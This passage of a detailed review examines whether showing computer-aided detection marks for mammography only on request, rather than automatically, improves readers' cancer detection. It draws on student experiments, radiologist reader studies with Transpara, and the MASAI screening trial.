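Kunar considered whether students had searched again more carefully once they saw a misplaced mark. This is unlikely, because the second answer took about half a second, compared with 1.25 seconds for the first. Kunar instead suggests that students trusted the mark and concluded they had missed something. If so, some of them changed their answer to "cancer" because of a box on harmless tissue, which counted as a success in the experiment.

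A simpler explanation is that students found some cancers in their unaided search and kept to their answer when the mark then appeared somewhere else. If they had trusted late marks more, they should also have raised more false alarms when a false mark appeared on a cancer-free image, and they should have accepted more of the correct marks. They did not raise more false alarms, and they missed more correctly marked cancers than when the marks were there from the start.

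Kunar suggests that the same tendency to stick with a first answer may explain why misses rose from 6% to 11% among correctly marked cancers. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Wilson and Fisher, 2022), a study of 19 veterinary radiologists, likewise found that participants who had to record a provisional decision before seeing AI advice considered the advice less useful.

Whether a first unaided answer is worthwhile depends on how often the software is right. In Kunar's experiment, answering unaided first raised misses by five percentage points among correctly marked cancers and lowered them by more than that among the rest. The size of the reduction depends on how Kunar calculated the overall figures. If every cancer counted equally, misses among cancers without a correct mark fell from about 64% to 36%. If each of the three kinds of mark counted equally, they fell from about 41% to 26%. The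 added and avoided misses would cancel out if the software correctly marked 85% of cancers under the first assumption, or 74% under the second. The Nijmegen group's workstation had a region for 82.5% of the cancers in 2010, so with software of that quality the advantage could be small or reversed.

Kunar also found, comparing the two experiments, that students missed fewer cancers when marks always followed (21%) than when they had to ask for them (32%). The experiments used different students, and Kunar urged only the second group to take their time. That advice probably doesn't explain the gap, because the second group did no better than the first with displayed marks (29% missed, against 26%).

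### Asking about an image or about a region

Kunar's version of on-demand CAD had one advantage over a click-to-query workstation that should have helped it find more cancers. Students who asked for help saw the CAD mark even if it was on a cancer they had overlooked. Click-to-query can correct such an oversight only if the reader happens to click in the right place.

However, the box had no region score, so students could not see whether the software rated a place as highly suspicious or only just worth marking. The masses were also easy to recognise once seen, so most misses were probably oversights, whereas click-to-query is meant to correct interpretation errors. The students' false alarms show that they did misjudge a lot of normal tissue, and region scores might have helped them there.

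The timing of the request may also have lowered uptake. Kunar's students had already answered when the program offered help, so accepting it meant reconsidering their decision. On the Nijmegen workstation, readers clicked on a shadow while they were still deciding what it was. In the 2010 experiment, readers opened 81% of the regions that the software had detected on cancers and about half of its false detections. They favoured cancers much more strongly in their clicks than the students did in their requests, but they also had far more experience, and a third of their examinations contained a cancer.

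Kunar cites the 2013 Nijmegen experiment as another sign of low uptake, because its radiologists queried only a limited number of places. But a radiologist can query few places and still use the software on every examination, for example by querying two shadows on each mammogram.

### Students in a hurry

Even in the second experiment, after Kunar had urged them to search properly, the students gave their first answer in little more than a second, whereas the British screening readers in Taib and colleagues' study took a median of 25 seconds over a mammogram without marks.

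The first experiment had a more serious problem with speed. Kunar removed one student who had answered in under 200 milliseconds, too fast to search a mammogram, on 82.5% of the images in the on-demand session. Kunar also removed 14.3% of the remaining students' data, nearly all of it because the answers were equally fast. Some of the answers that Kunar kept may also have been careless, because a student who answers after 300 milliseconds has hardly looked at the image either. In the second experiment, Kunar had to remove only 1.1% of the data.

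Students hurrying through 1,000 images have a reason to skip an optional step, so the 34% uptake may partly reflect how much they wanted to finish. A radiologist has more at stake, and motivation affects performance on this kind of task. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025) found that students in a similar experiment, with 4% prevalence, missed fewer cancers after reading about the medical importance of the search. Signing a pledge to do their best made no difference.

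Patterson and Kunar (2024), in *The message matters*, defend experiments with untrained readers on the grounds that everyone searches according to the same basic principles and that clinical studies have confirmed some of the laboratory findings. This is a reasonable defence of using students to study how marks affect visual search. It is less convincing for studying how often readers ask for help, which depends on how serious they think missing a cancer would be, how much they trust the software and how much time they have.

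### The conflict with earlier experiments

Two earlier studies, by Hupse and colleagues and by Drew and colleagues, found benefits from on-demand CAD. Kunar offers two reasons for the different results. Hupse and colleagues used a set in which four in ten examinations contained a cancer, and Drew and colleagues awarded points for good performance, which may have encouraged students to consult the software. Neither group reported how often participants used it. Kunar argues that if they used it on most images, their reading would have resembled the design in which CAD marks always appear after the reader's first answer.

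Drew and colleagues' students benefited slightly from on-demand CAD when a tenth of the images contained a target. Kunar's experiments had the same proportion of images with targets, so prevalence cannot explain why the results disagree. High uptake cannot fully explain the disagreement with Hupse and colleagues. They compared on-demand CAD with marks displayed after an unaided first look, which is close to the design that did best in Kunar's second experiment. If frequent querying only reproduced the effect of such marks, the two designs should have done about equally well, but on-demand CAD did better. The region scores, which readers saw only when they queried, are a more likely reason for the difference.

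The studies also used different baselines. The earlier benefits were improvements over reading without CAD, but neither of Kunar's experiments included a session without it. Students who could ask for marks may have done better than they would have alone, even though they missed more cancers than with displayed marks. For the same reason, the second experiment does not rule out a safety-net effect, in which people search less carefully when they know marks will follow. Kunar argues that the experiment's low miss rate counts against this effect, but testing it would require comparing the first search with a search that no marks follow.

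### How often people ask for help elsewhere

Kunar's suggestion about incentives seems plausible, but payment can also make people ask for help less often. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) gave participants six difficult questions about details in films and let them ask an AI for each answer. In two of the experiments, participants who were not paid for accuracy consulted the AI on an average of 5.4 and 5.3 questions. When participants gained money for correct answers and lost it for wrong ones, the averages fell to 4.9 and 4.5. The researchers had chosen questions that the AI nearly always got wrong, so participants who cared about accuracy had good reason to avoid it. With better software, payment might have the opposite effect.

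Clinicians in two other studies also asked for help more often than Kunar's students did. In *Upskilling or deskilling?* (Savardi, Signoroni and colleagues, 2025), eight radiology residents rated the severity of COVID-19 pneumonia on chest X-rays. When they could click a button to see the software's ratings, they did so in 70% of cases, though less often in the most severe ones. They were rating visible disease with software that outperformed the average radiologist, so they had more reason to consult it than someone who believes an image is normal.

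Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe how Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, changed its AI tool. The first version commented on a patient's care only when the clinician clicked a button, and clinicians used it in about 60% of visits. Penda then rebuilt the tool to check every visit in the background and interrupt only for serious concerns. A hospital that relied on CAD to catch oversights would have a similar problem with 60% uptake, because the software could not help with the other 40% of patients.

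A little extra effort can greatly reduce how often people see a computer's advice. In an experiment described in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), participants had to type a code to see an AI's recommendation. They obtained it in 50.7% of rounds when the code had four characters and in 24.6% when it had ten, partly because many attempts to enter the longer code failed. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) reports that people also asked for AI's advice more often if they thought more highly of its abilities, but not if they used AI more in daily life.

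Optional help therefore does not have to mean low uptake, and a hospital might raise uptake by making queries quick and using software its readers trust. Even so, Kunar's objection applies to any plan to replace one of two radiologists with on-demand CAD, because a second radiologist examines every mammogram, while on-demand CAD helps only with those the reader queries.

### Advice on request outside medicine

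Researchers have also tested advice on request as a way to stop people following wrong advice. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) asked 199 people to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates in pictured meals, with help from a simulated AI that was right 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to click for the suggestion, give their own answer first or wait 30 seconds. When the AI was wrong, participants in these three delayed designs followed it 48% of the time, compared with 64% for those who saw the advice immediately. In these cases they chose the right ingredient 27% of the time, compared with 8% with immediate advice and 49% with no AI, so the delays removed only part of the harm. Across all meals, the delayed designs did no better than immediate advice. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant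 differences among the three delayed designs and did not report how often people clicked, so the result can't be credited to advice on request in particular. Such delays also may not work everywhere, since *AI Watchdog* (2026) reports that three similar measures failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations in an experiment with 373 participants on psychiatric patients' risk of violence.

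## How readers respond to a score and to an empty query

When readers ask about a region, they get either a mark with a region score or an empty query. In two experiments published by Du-Crow, Astley and Hulleman in 2020, participants accepted most of the false marks they opened, especially those with high scores, and almost never reported a place where the query came back empty. On-demand CAD did not help them find more targets. However, the region scores in these experiments were much less informative than those of real software.

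### Clusters in synthetic images

The participants, most of them in their early twenties, had no expertise in reading mammograms. They looked for clusters of microcalcifications, which the researchers had taken from images of surgically removed breast tissue and inserted into computer-generated noise. The noise resembled glandular tissue but had none of the linear structures of a real breast.

In Experiment 1, each participant read 100 images without CAD and 100 with on-demand CAD. Forty images in each set contained a cluster, but participants knew only that the share was between 1% and 50%. The number of participants is 44 in the article's abstract but 42 in its methods section.

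The simulated software marked 36 of the 40 clusters and made 200 false marks, an average of two per image. When a participant clicked on a marked place, a circle appeared with a region score between 1 and 100. Its colour ranged from yellow for low scores to red for high ones. Participants reported a cluster by placing a removable marker on it.

| | Without CAD | On-demand CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Clusters found | 67.3% | 65.7% |
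| False reports per image | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| Share of the image covered by gaze | 65.1% | 66.0% |
| Time per image | 12.1 seconds | 13.4 seconds |

None of these differences was statistically significant. The confidence interval for the change in the share of clusters found includes a gain of up to about four percentage points and a loss of up to seven.

### Why the software did not help

Participants seldom saw the software's result for the clusters they missed. The median participant opened 15 of the 36 correct marks and reported 92.8% of those clusters, or about 14. Participants found about 26 clusters on average, so they reported roughly 12 without opening a mark. They missed about 14 clusters and had opened the mark for only about one of them. These figures are approximate because they mix medians with averages, but they suggest that most misses were oversights, which on-demand CAD cannot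 correct. Du-Crow and colleagues raise the same possibility and note that the synthetic images gave participants few clues about where to look.

The region scores were also a poor guide to which marks were correct. For a correct mark, the score reflected how many people had found that cluster unaided in an earlier experiment, so the clusters people least needed help finding had the highest scores. For false marks, the researchers drew scores at random from the same distribution, so a score of 90 was as typical of harmless background as of a cluster.

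Real region scores are much more informative than those in Experiment 1. In the Nijmegen group's 2013 work, the software's scores alone distinguished cancer from normal tissue almost as well as certified radiologists did. Experiment 1 is therefore weak evidence against on-demand CAD with good scores. It is more useful for showing how people react to a score or to the absence of a mark.

### Belief in the marks that participants opened

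| Result of the query | Number available | Median number of queries | Median share reported as a cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct mark | 36 | 15 | 92.8% |
| False mark | 200 | 10 | 71.3% |
| Empty query | – | 107.5 | 1.2% |

Guided by their own suspicions, participants opened about 42% of the correct marks but only 5% of the false ones, whereas the Nijmegen readers of 2010 opened about half of their software's false marks. Opened marks were therefore fairly trustworthy, with 60% correct by these medians. Du-Crow and colleagues give a less favourable ratio of 1.36 false marks for every correct one, perhaps because a few participants clicked far more than the rest.

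The scores of the false marks are better evidence of anchoring than the 71.3% figure. The researchers assigned those scores at random, so a high score could not reflect anything in the image. Participants still reported false marks more often when the score was higher, so the number itself must have influenced them. Higher scores had a stronger effect on correct marks, but that result is harder to interpret because the high-scoring clusters were also easier to see. The 71.3% figure does not prove anchoring by itself, because participants presumably clicked on places that already looked like clusters, and the figure includes markers that they had placed before the query and then kept.

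Hiding the marks greatly reduced the number of false marks that people saw, but perhaps not the number they accepted. In the group's safety-net study, which displayed the marks, participants accepted about 14% of the 48 false marks they looked at, or roughly seven. With on-demand CAD, participants accepted about 71% of the ten false marks they saw, also roughly seven.

False reports had increased with displayed marks but did not increase with on-demand CAD. Du-Crow and colleagues think the most likely reason is that participants saw fewer false marks. But participants accepted about as many false marks as they had with displayed marks, so something else probably contributed. They may have clicked mainly on places they would have reported anyway, and they may have dropped other false reports because their queries were empty.

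### Reassurance from an empty query

About four in five queries came back empty, and participants reported a cluster at the queried spot after only 1.2% of these. This was sensible, because few empty queries were likely to be on a real cluster. If participants queried unmarked clusters as often as marked ones, the median participant would have clicked on one or two of the four unmarked clusters, and about 1.6% of the empty queries would have been on a real cluster.

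The two percentages are close, but the reported places may not have been the real clusters. Du-Crow and colleagues give no separate detection rate for the four unmarked clusters, so the experiment does not show how many of these clusters participants noticed, queried and then dismissed. It does show that people give great weight to an empty query, which suggests a risk that they will dismiss cancers the software misses.

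How much weight an empty query deserves depends on how often the software marks the kind of lesion the reader suspects. Suppose that 90% of queries on harmless tissue come back empty, roughly as in this experiment. The table gives the chance that a place is cancer after an empty query:

| Share of such cancers that the software marks | Reader first thought 50% | Reader first thought 10% |
|---|---|---|
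| 90% | 10% | 1.2% |
| 70% | 25% | 3.6% |
| 50% | 36% | 5.8% |

An empty query is strongly reassuring when the software usually marks the type of cancer in question. If it marks that type only half the time, a reader who put the chance of cancer at 50% before the query should still put it at about one in three afterward, which is ample reason for recall. A single overall sensitivity figure would not show this difference, so readers would need separate figures for masses, distorted tissue and calcifications.

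Experienced readers also appear to take a missing mark as reassurance. In Alberdi and colleagues' study, when CAD placed no marks on a cancer patient's mammograms, readers with CAD made the correct decision 21% of the time, compared with 46% for readers without it. Excluding six cancers that were probably invisible on the mammograms, the figures were 33% and 54%. On unmarked mammograms from healthy women, readers with CAD were correct 94% of the time, compared with 88% for readers without it. Differences between the two groups of readers may account for part of these gaps.

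Alberdi and colleagues suggest two ways a missing mark could cause a miss. Readers may search an unmarked mammogram less carefully, or they may notice an abnormality and then reinterpret it as harmless. On-demand CAD should keep readers from searching less carefully, because they cannot tell in advance that a mammogram has no marks. An empty query can still lead them to reinterpret an abnormality they have noticed.

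### Adding an examination score

In Experiment 2, Du-Crow and colleagues gave 43 participants on-demand CAD throughout. For half the images, they also displayed an examination score from 1 to 10 below the image. Unlike the region scores, this score was informative, at least at the top of the scale:

| Examination score | Images with a cluster | Images without a cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 28 | 6 |
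| 9 | 3 | 6 |
| 8 | 2 | 6 |
| 1 to 7 | 7 | 42 |

When shown a score, participants spent over 10% longer on images scored above 5 and over 5% less time on images scored below 4 than they did on the same images without a score. The average time per image rose from 13.9 to 15.7 seconds, a statistically significant increase.

The extra time brought no clear benefit. Participants found 67.1% of the clusters with the examination score and 64.1% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. Even among the 28 cluster images with a score of 10, the gain of 4.6 percentage points could easily have been due to chance. False reports followed the score closely, rising by more than 34% on images with scores above 7 and falling by more than 13% on images with scores of 1, 2 or 4. Across all images, they rose from 0.33 to 0.40 per image, but this increase was not statistically significant.

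Participants could infer from a high examination score that an image probably contained a cluster, but not where it was. Some participants seem to have searched until they found something to report. This was often a mistake at scores of 8 and 9, because only five of those 17 images contained a cluster.

When participants opened a mark, their decision depended largely on the region score, and the examination score made little difference. After an empty query, the examination score was the only score they had, and they made more false reports when it was high. A high examination score may have made an empty query less reassuring. This could help a reader catch a cancer that the software had not marked, if the software still rated the whole examination as suspicious. It would not help if the software calculated the examination score from its region scores, because a cancer without a region would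 not raise that score.

Radiologists also spend less time on examinations that software tags as normal. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, a study of German screening, found a median reading time of 16 seconds for examinations tagged as normal and 30 seconds for those the software left unclassified. The researchers could measure reading times only in the group with AI. Examinations tagged as normal may be easier to read, so the tag may not have caused the whole difference.

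A low number can slow readers down if it expresses the software's confidence in its own advice. In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), a study of breast cancer diagnosis, users trusted the AI less, agreed with it less often and took longer over a diagnosis when it displayed low confidence. In Du-Crow and colleagues' study, however, a low score meant that a cluster was unlikely, so participants spent less time on the image. Low region scores also seemed to reassure some readers in Taib and colleagues' experiment. A workstation that displays only "12" beside a region should make clear whether the number means that the region is probably harmless or that the software's confidence in its assessment is low.

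### Graded marks that need no click

In the 2013 Nijmegen study, the hidden marks had scores and the displayed marks did not, so the effects of hiding and scoring are hard to separate. Experiments that display graded marks without a click help, because any benefit of grading in those experiments cannot come from hiding the marks.

The 2016 experiment with clusters of coloured dots is the cleanest test. Participants saw six clusters at a time, chose the one most like a target and rated how sure they were. In one condition, plain outlines marked the clusters that scored above a threshold. In another, every cluster had an outline whose colour showed the strength of the software's evidence. Participants distinguished targets from distractors better with the graded outlines, as measured by the area under the ROC curve.

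A follow-up in the same study used coloured symbols beside the clusters and added a version that showed grades only for clusters above the threshold. This version also beat plain marks, although both marked the same clusters, so the advantage came from the grades and did not require information about every item. The advantage was small, and it was weaker in another follow-up that included targets at 10% prevalence.

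Grading was more likely to help in this task than it would be in mammography. The simulated software used evidence independent of the colours participants saw, so every score added new information. Mammography software analyses the same image as the radiologist and may misjudge the same tissue. The six separate clusters also required almost no searching, so the experiment did not test whether displayed marks would draw attention away from an unmarked target.

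Evidence from real mammograms is less conclusive. In *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions*, Gilbert, Astley and colleagues (2008) studied a version of ImageChecker that drew larger marks where it calculated a higher likelihood of cancer. Eight British readers, who had all trained with the software for two months, examined film mammograms unaided and then with the marks displayed. The table gives the share of women recalled by the size of the largest mark. For women with cancer, it counts only marks on the cancer.

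| Type of mark | Small mark | Large mark |
|---|---|---|
| Mass, woman with cancer | 17 of 24 (71%) | 49 of 52 (94%) |
| Calcification, woman with cancer | 11 of 14 (79%) | 13 of 19 (68%) |
| Mass, woman without cancer | 14 of 275 (5%) | 19 of 197 (10%) |
| Calcification, woman without cancer | 2 of 72 (3%) | 5 of 11 (45%) |

Readers recalled women with large mass marks more often, whether or not they had cancer. Mark size carried some information, since 68% of the mass marks on cancers were large, compared with 42% of those on healthy women. But the software drew large marks on tissue that looked suspicious, and readers might have recalled those women anyway. Gilbert and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of mark size from that of the cancer's appearance. They suggest having readers examine the same mammograms with marks of a single size. Du-Crow and colleagues avoided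 this problem for false marks by assigning scores at random, and showed that a score can sway people even when it reflects nothing in the image.

These results suggest that scores improve readers' judgment more than hiding the marks does. Grades helped in the dot experiment even though every mark was visible. Hiding the marks brought no gain in Experiment 1, where the scores could not separate correct marks from false ones. However, the many oversights in that experiment would have limited the benefit of better scores too. If this is right, displaying the scores with the marks could give radiologists much of the advantage that the Nijmegen group found for on-demand CAD. The main reasons to hide the marks would then be to protect the reader's search and to keep the many false marks at a low threshold out of view.

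A direct test would give radiologists the same marks and scores and vary only whether these appeared automatically or on request. Gommers and colleagues' earlier experiment compared reading with region scores to reading without AI, according to HealthDay's *AI support improves breast cancer detection accuracy in mammography*, so it could not answer this question. RSNA reports that the group went on to study whether AI information should appear as soon as a radiologist opens a case or only on request.

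## Click-to-query in a commercial mammography system

ScreenPoint Medical, a company spun off from the Nijmegen group's hospital, included the group's click-to-query design in its commercial program, Transpara. Transpara also offered displayed marks and an examination score, and in more recent studies radiologists pressed one button to see all the marks instead of querying regions one by one. In studies, radiologists read mammograms more accurately with Transpara than without it, but these results do not show that the click helped. When researchers later compared showing marks on request with showing them from the start, accuracy was almost the same.

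### Three kinds of help in one program

*Detection of breast cancer with mammography* (Rodríguez-Ruiz, Krupinski and colleagues, 2019) describes how version 1.3.0 let radiologists click on any part of the breast. If the software had found something there, it showed a region score from 1 to 100, with 100 the most suspicious. Otherwise, it showed only a small cross where the radiologist had clicked.

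The program could also display marks without a query. Its threshold for these was very strict for soft-tissue lesions (masses, asymmetries and distorted tissue), with 0.02 false marks per image, and looser for calcifications, with 0.2. A standard four-image examination would therefore have nearly one false calcification mark on average, while a false soft-tissue mark would appear about once in every 12 or 13 examinations. Because of the strict soft-tissue threshold, radiologists would often have had to click on a doubtful mass to see the software's assessment. Relying more on queries for soft-tissue lesions fits the earlier evidence, since the Nijmegen experiments had tested querying only for masses and distortions.

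The third kind of help was an examination score from 1 to 10, which stayed on the screen throughout. ScreenPoint calibrated it so that about a tenth of screening examinations received each score. Radiologists could ignore the marks and never click, but they could not avoid the score, so their first look at the images was no longer independent of the software. The student experiments had already shown that such a score changes how long people search.

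### Fourteen radiologists and 240 examinations

Rodríguez-Ruiz and colleagues had 14 American radiologists read 240 examinations with and without Transpara. Of these, 100 showed cancer, 40 had led to false-positive recalls, and 100 were normal. The researchers balanced the order of the two readings, as the Nijmegen group had in 2010, and separated them by at least four weeks.

| | Without CAD | With Transpara | P value |
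|---|---|---|---|
| Area under the ROC curve | 0.87 | 0.89 | .002 |
| Sensitivity | 83% | 86% | .046 |
| Specificity | 77% | 79% | .06 |
| Time per examination | 146 seconds | 149 seconds | .15 |

The average radiologist found three more of the 100 cancers and recalled three fewer of the 140 women without cancer. The area under the curve rose for 12 of the 14 radiologists and did not change for the other two. In 32 examinations, at least three radiologists changed their assessment when they had the software. The number of correct readings rose in 23 of these and fell in nine. Four radiologists recalled one woman with an invasive cancer unaided, and 11 recalled her with Transpara. But the number who recalled one healthy woman also rose, from one to five.

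ScreenPoint paid for the study and employed some of its authors, although the others controlled the data.

*Impact of artificial intelligence support on accuracy and reading time* (van Winkel, Rodríguez-Ruiz and colleagues, 2021) made the same comparison for tomosynthesis, which shows the breast as a stack of thin slices. Eighteen radiologists read 240 examinations. With the software, the area under the curve rose from 0.83 to 0.86 and average reading time fell from 41 to 36 seconds.

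### Why the click cannot take the credit

The 2019 study compared the complete software with no software, so its results could have been the same whether the gain came entirely from the examination score or entirely from the click. Separating the two effects would have required some sessions with only the click, or with everything except the click.

A record of the clicks would have helped show how much querying mattered. If radiologists had queried only a few places, or had improved just as much on examinations where they never clicked, querying could not have mattered much. Rodríguez-Ruiz and colleagues suggest that the more experienced radiologists may have gained less because they queried too freely, an idea they take from the 2013 Nijmegen study. But they did not report how often radiologists clicked, and the main results of the tomosynthesis study do not include a count either.

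Reading times suggest that the examination score was one of the features that affected how radiologists read. With Transpara, they spent 11% less time on examinations scored 1 to 5 and 2% more on those scored 6 to 10. Queries that returned no findings might also have reassured them, but a low score visible from the start is a simpler explanation for the shorter reading times.

The results by lesion type don't show whether querying was the main source of the gain. If it was, soft-tissue lesions should have benefited more than calcifications, because the software displayed so few soft-tissue marks without a query. The area under the curve rose by about 0.02 for both, but these estimates were too imprecise to rule out a real difference.

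### How the display changed

Clicking is less prominent in descriptions of later versions. *Results from a Swedish model-based analysis of the cost-effectiveness* lists marks on suspicious regions and an examination score for version 1.7.0, but no query. *Performance of an Artificial Intelligence Support System on Screening Mammography Cases*, published in December 2025, still calls the region score of version 1.7.1 an "interactive decision support score" but does not describe clicking. In two recent Nijmegen experiments with version 2.1.0, radiologists saw a risk category as soon as they opened an examination. Gommers's doctoral thesis, *Improving Screening Mammography Interpretation* (2026), describes both experiments in full.

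| Version | Results for regions | Result for the whole examination |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3.0 | Region score on a click; displayed marks also available | Score from 1 to 10, always visible |
| 1.7.0 | Marks | Score from 1 to 10, grouped as low, intermediate or elevated risk |
| 1.7.1 | Up to two marks per breast, with no number for scores of 42 or less | Highest region score, in three risk groups |
| 2.1.0 in the 2025 experiment | One button reveals all marks and their scores | One of four risk categories, visible at once |
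| 2.1.0-A in the 2026 experiment | Marks after pressing a button, or at once | One of three risk categories, visible at once |

With the single button, the coarser form of on-demand CAD, one request displays every mark on the examination. As in Kunar's experiments, this can reveal a mark on a cancer the reader overlooked, but it also shows the reader every false mark.

*Assessing the robustness of AI lesion risk scores at different exposure settings* reports that version 2.1.0 of the software looks up the examination score from the highest region score. In version 1.7.3, any region score of 60 or more gave the top examination score of 10, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. The examination score therefore does not help catch a cancer that has no region.

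The link also weakens the protection that hidden marks provide. In the version used for the 2026 experiment, a "low" category means that the examination has no marks. A radiologist who sees "low" on opening the images therefore knows this immediately, without having to query every suspicious place.

### Twelve radiologists and an eye tracker

In the 2025 experiment by Gommers and colleagues, 12 Dutch screening radiologists with four to 32 years of experience read 150 examinations, half of them from women with cancer, while a camera tracked their eyes. When they used the software, they saw the risk category immediately and could press the button to reveal the marks.

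| | Without CAD | With Transpara | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area under the ROC curve | 0.93 | 0.97 | < .001 |
| Sensitivity | 81.7% | 87.2% | .06 |
| Specificity | 89.0% | 91.1% | .46 |
| Time per examination | 29.4 seconds | 30.8 seconds | .33 |
| Share of the breast covered by gaze | 11.1% | 9.5% | .004 |
| Time spent looking at the lesion | 4.4 seconds | 5.4 seconds | .006 |
| Time until the first look at the lesion | 3.4 seconds | 3.8 seconds | .13 |

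Individual results varied widely around these averages. One radiologist's sensitivity rose from 65% to 84%, while another's fell from 91% to 83%. All 12 had read the same examinations without Transpara in a study at least 52 days earlier, so familiarity with the cases may account for part of the change.

The risk category alone could explain the whole gain in accuracy. The table below gives the average share of correct readings without and with the software for each category of examination.

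| Risk category | Cancers | Correctly recalled | Cancer-free examinations | Correctly passed as normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 | – | 47 | 93.8% → 98.2% |
| Intermediate | 4 | 46% → 40% | 24 | 86.8% → 85.8% |
| Medium-high | 12 | 54.9% → 61.8% | 4 | 46% → 40% |
| Very high | 59 | 89.5% → 95.6% | 0 | – |

The area under the ROC curve equals the chance that a randomly chosen cancer examination receives a higher rating than a randomly chosen cancer-free one, with ties counting as half. There are 75 × 75 = 5,625 such pairs. Ranking them by category alone gives 5,537 correct, or 0.98. Someone who read the category and never looked at a mammogram would have done slightly better than the radiologists with Transpara, who reached 0.97. (A technical error displayed five low-risk examinations as intermediate, but allowing for it still gives 0.98.)

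Jeremy Wolfe, a Harvard researcher on visual search, also noticed how well the software did alone. In an editorial quoted in AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*, he wrote that the readers "could have had more faith in this AI". They would have done better on this set if they had trusted it fully, but the table also shows that trusting the software can lead readers to miss a cancer when its category is misleading. Eight of the 12 radiologists recalled one woman with an invasive cancer when they read unaided, but only four did when they could see that the software had put her examination in the intermediate category.

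### What the eye tracking shows about independent search

The coverage figures are far lower than the roughly 65% in the Manchester student experiments because the radiologists viewed all four images on a large monitor, where each fixation covers a small part of the total. Comparing the two sessions is more useful, and shows that the radiologists looked at less of the breast with Transpara.

The radiologists' gaze covered 7.5% of the breast before they pressed the button and 4.7% afterwards. Gommers and colleagues conclude that delaying the marks seems to help radiologists keep their own search strategy. The steady time to first look at the lesion fits this view, since marks that guided the search from the start should have shortened it. Gommers compares the marks to visual cues in RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms*, but if they worked as cues, they did so mainly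 after a first search.

But the radiologists already knew the risk category during that first search, so it was not independent of the software. It also covered less of the breast than a complete unaided reading did. Perhaps a low category reassured them, or they left part of the search until after the marks appeared. Reading times support the first explanation. With the software, radiologists spent 20.1 seconds on low-risk examinations, compared with 25.1 without it, and 47.2 seconds on medium-high-risk ones, compared with 36.7.

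The order of the sessions may also have caused the difference. In Matsumoto and colleagues' chest X-ray experiment, where the session with marks came first, coverage was higher with marks. Readers in both experiments covered less in the later session, when the images were familiar, so neither result is good evidence of how marks affect coverage.

Gommers and colleagues also sorted the missed cancers by how long each radiologist had looked at the lesion. Their percentages correspond to approximately these numbers of misses among 900 readings of cancers:

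| Longest look at the missed lesion | Without CAD | With Transpara |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | 10 |
| One second or less | 50 | 24 |
| More than one second | 94 | 81 |
| Total | 165 | 115 |

Without the software, radiologists had looked for a long time at more than half of the lesions they missed. These misses were probably interpretation errors, which querying is meant to correct. With the software, they fell by only about a seventh, while the other two groups of misses fell by half. The software seems to have helped largely by getting radiologists to look, or look longer, at lesions they would have passed over. A high-risk category or a set of marks can do that, but a query requires the radiologist to have noticed the lesion already.

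That reading of the figures is tentative because the change in the mix of errors was not statistically significant, and some lesions may have moved from one category of error to another. For example, a mark may have led a radiologist to study a cancer they would otherwise have only glanced at, and they may still have dismissed it. That miss would then count as an error of judgment, making the software appear to have corrected fewer of those errors than it did.

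### Marks at once against marks on request

The second experiment in Gommers's thesis comes close to the direct test missing from earlier studies. Nine Dutch screening radiologists read 150 examinations three times: without CAD, with marks hidden until they pressed a button, and with marks displayed from the start. Both CAD conditions used the same marks and region scores and showed the risk category immediately. Each radiologist completed the sessions in random order, with at least 18 days between readings.

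Half the women had cancer. The researchers deliberately included many examinations that the software got wrong, either by scoring a cancer below 43 or by scoring a healthy woman 43 or more. The table shows the area under the ROC curve.

| Examinations | Without CAD | Marks on request | Marks at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 150 | 0.800 | 0.830 | 0.829 |
| 102 on which the software was right | 0.899 | 0.967 | 0.970 |
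| 48 on which the software was wrong | 0.383 | 0.230 | 0.213 |

Both CAD conditions improved accuracy when the software was right and reduced it when the software was wrong. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the two conditions in any row of the table. Reading took an average of 35 seconds in both, compared with 32 seconds without CAD. Radiologists reading without CAD scored only 0.383 on the cases the software got wrong, which shows that these cases also mislead people. The radiologists tended to rate the healthy women in these cases as more suspicious than the women whose cancers the software had missed.

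The published percentages imply that nine of the 48 examinations contained a cancer that the software had scored as low risk. Nine radiologists read these examinations, making 81 readings in each condition. They recalled the woman in 22 readings without CAD, 16 with marks on request and 10 with marks shown at once. Hiding the marks can't directly explain the difference between 16 and 10, because in both CAD conditions the radiologist saw the word "low" and a mammogram with no marks. The difference may be due to chance. Or seeing marks at once on most cancers in other examinations may have made radiologists more inclined to trust the absence of marks.

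The other 39 examinations came from healthy women and had false marks, which makes them a fairer test of the delay. Specificity was 60.1% without CAD, 56.7% with marks on request and 57.3% with marks shown at once. Delaying the marks until radiologists requested them did not help them resist false ones. The thesis does not report the number of requests. If radiologists pressed the button almost every time the category was above low, the marks appeared only a few seconds later than in the other condition.

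These results strengthen the case that region scores, rather than hiding the marks, explain most of the advantage of on-demand CAD in the 2013 study, because the advantage disappeared once both conditions had scores. The comparison did not test the Nijmegen group's original design, in which readers queried each region separately and saw no assessment of the whole examination. Gommers also suggests testing the effect of withholding the category next.

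The radiologists liked having the choice even though it did not make them more accurate. All nine wanted CAD, and seven preferred to see the marks only on request. Three of those seven would have hidden the risk category as well.

### Transpara in the MASAI trial and in screening

The largest test of Transpara is MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), a randomized trial in Sweden with about 106,000 women. It compared standard reading by two radiologists with a method in which Transpara 1.7.0 first sorted the examinations by cancer risk. One radiologist read the low-risk examinations, and two read the high-risk ones. The software also gave these radiologists examination scores and marks to support their decisions. In the full results, published in *The Lancet* in January 2026, screening with the software detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for standard reading,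 without more false alarms. Cancers diagnosed between screening rounds were 12% less common with the software, but this difference could be due to chance.

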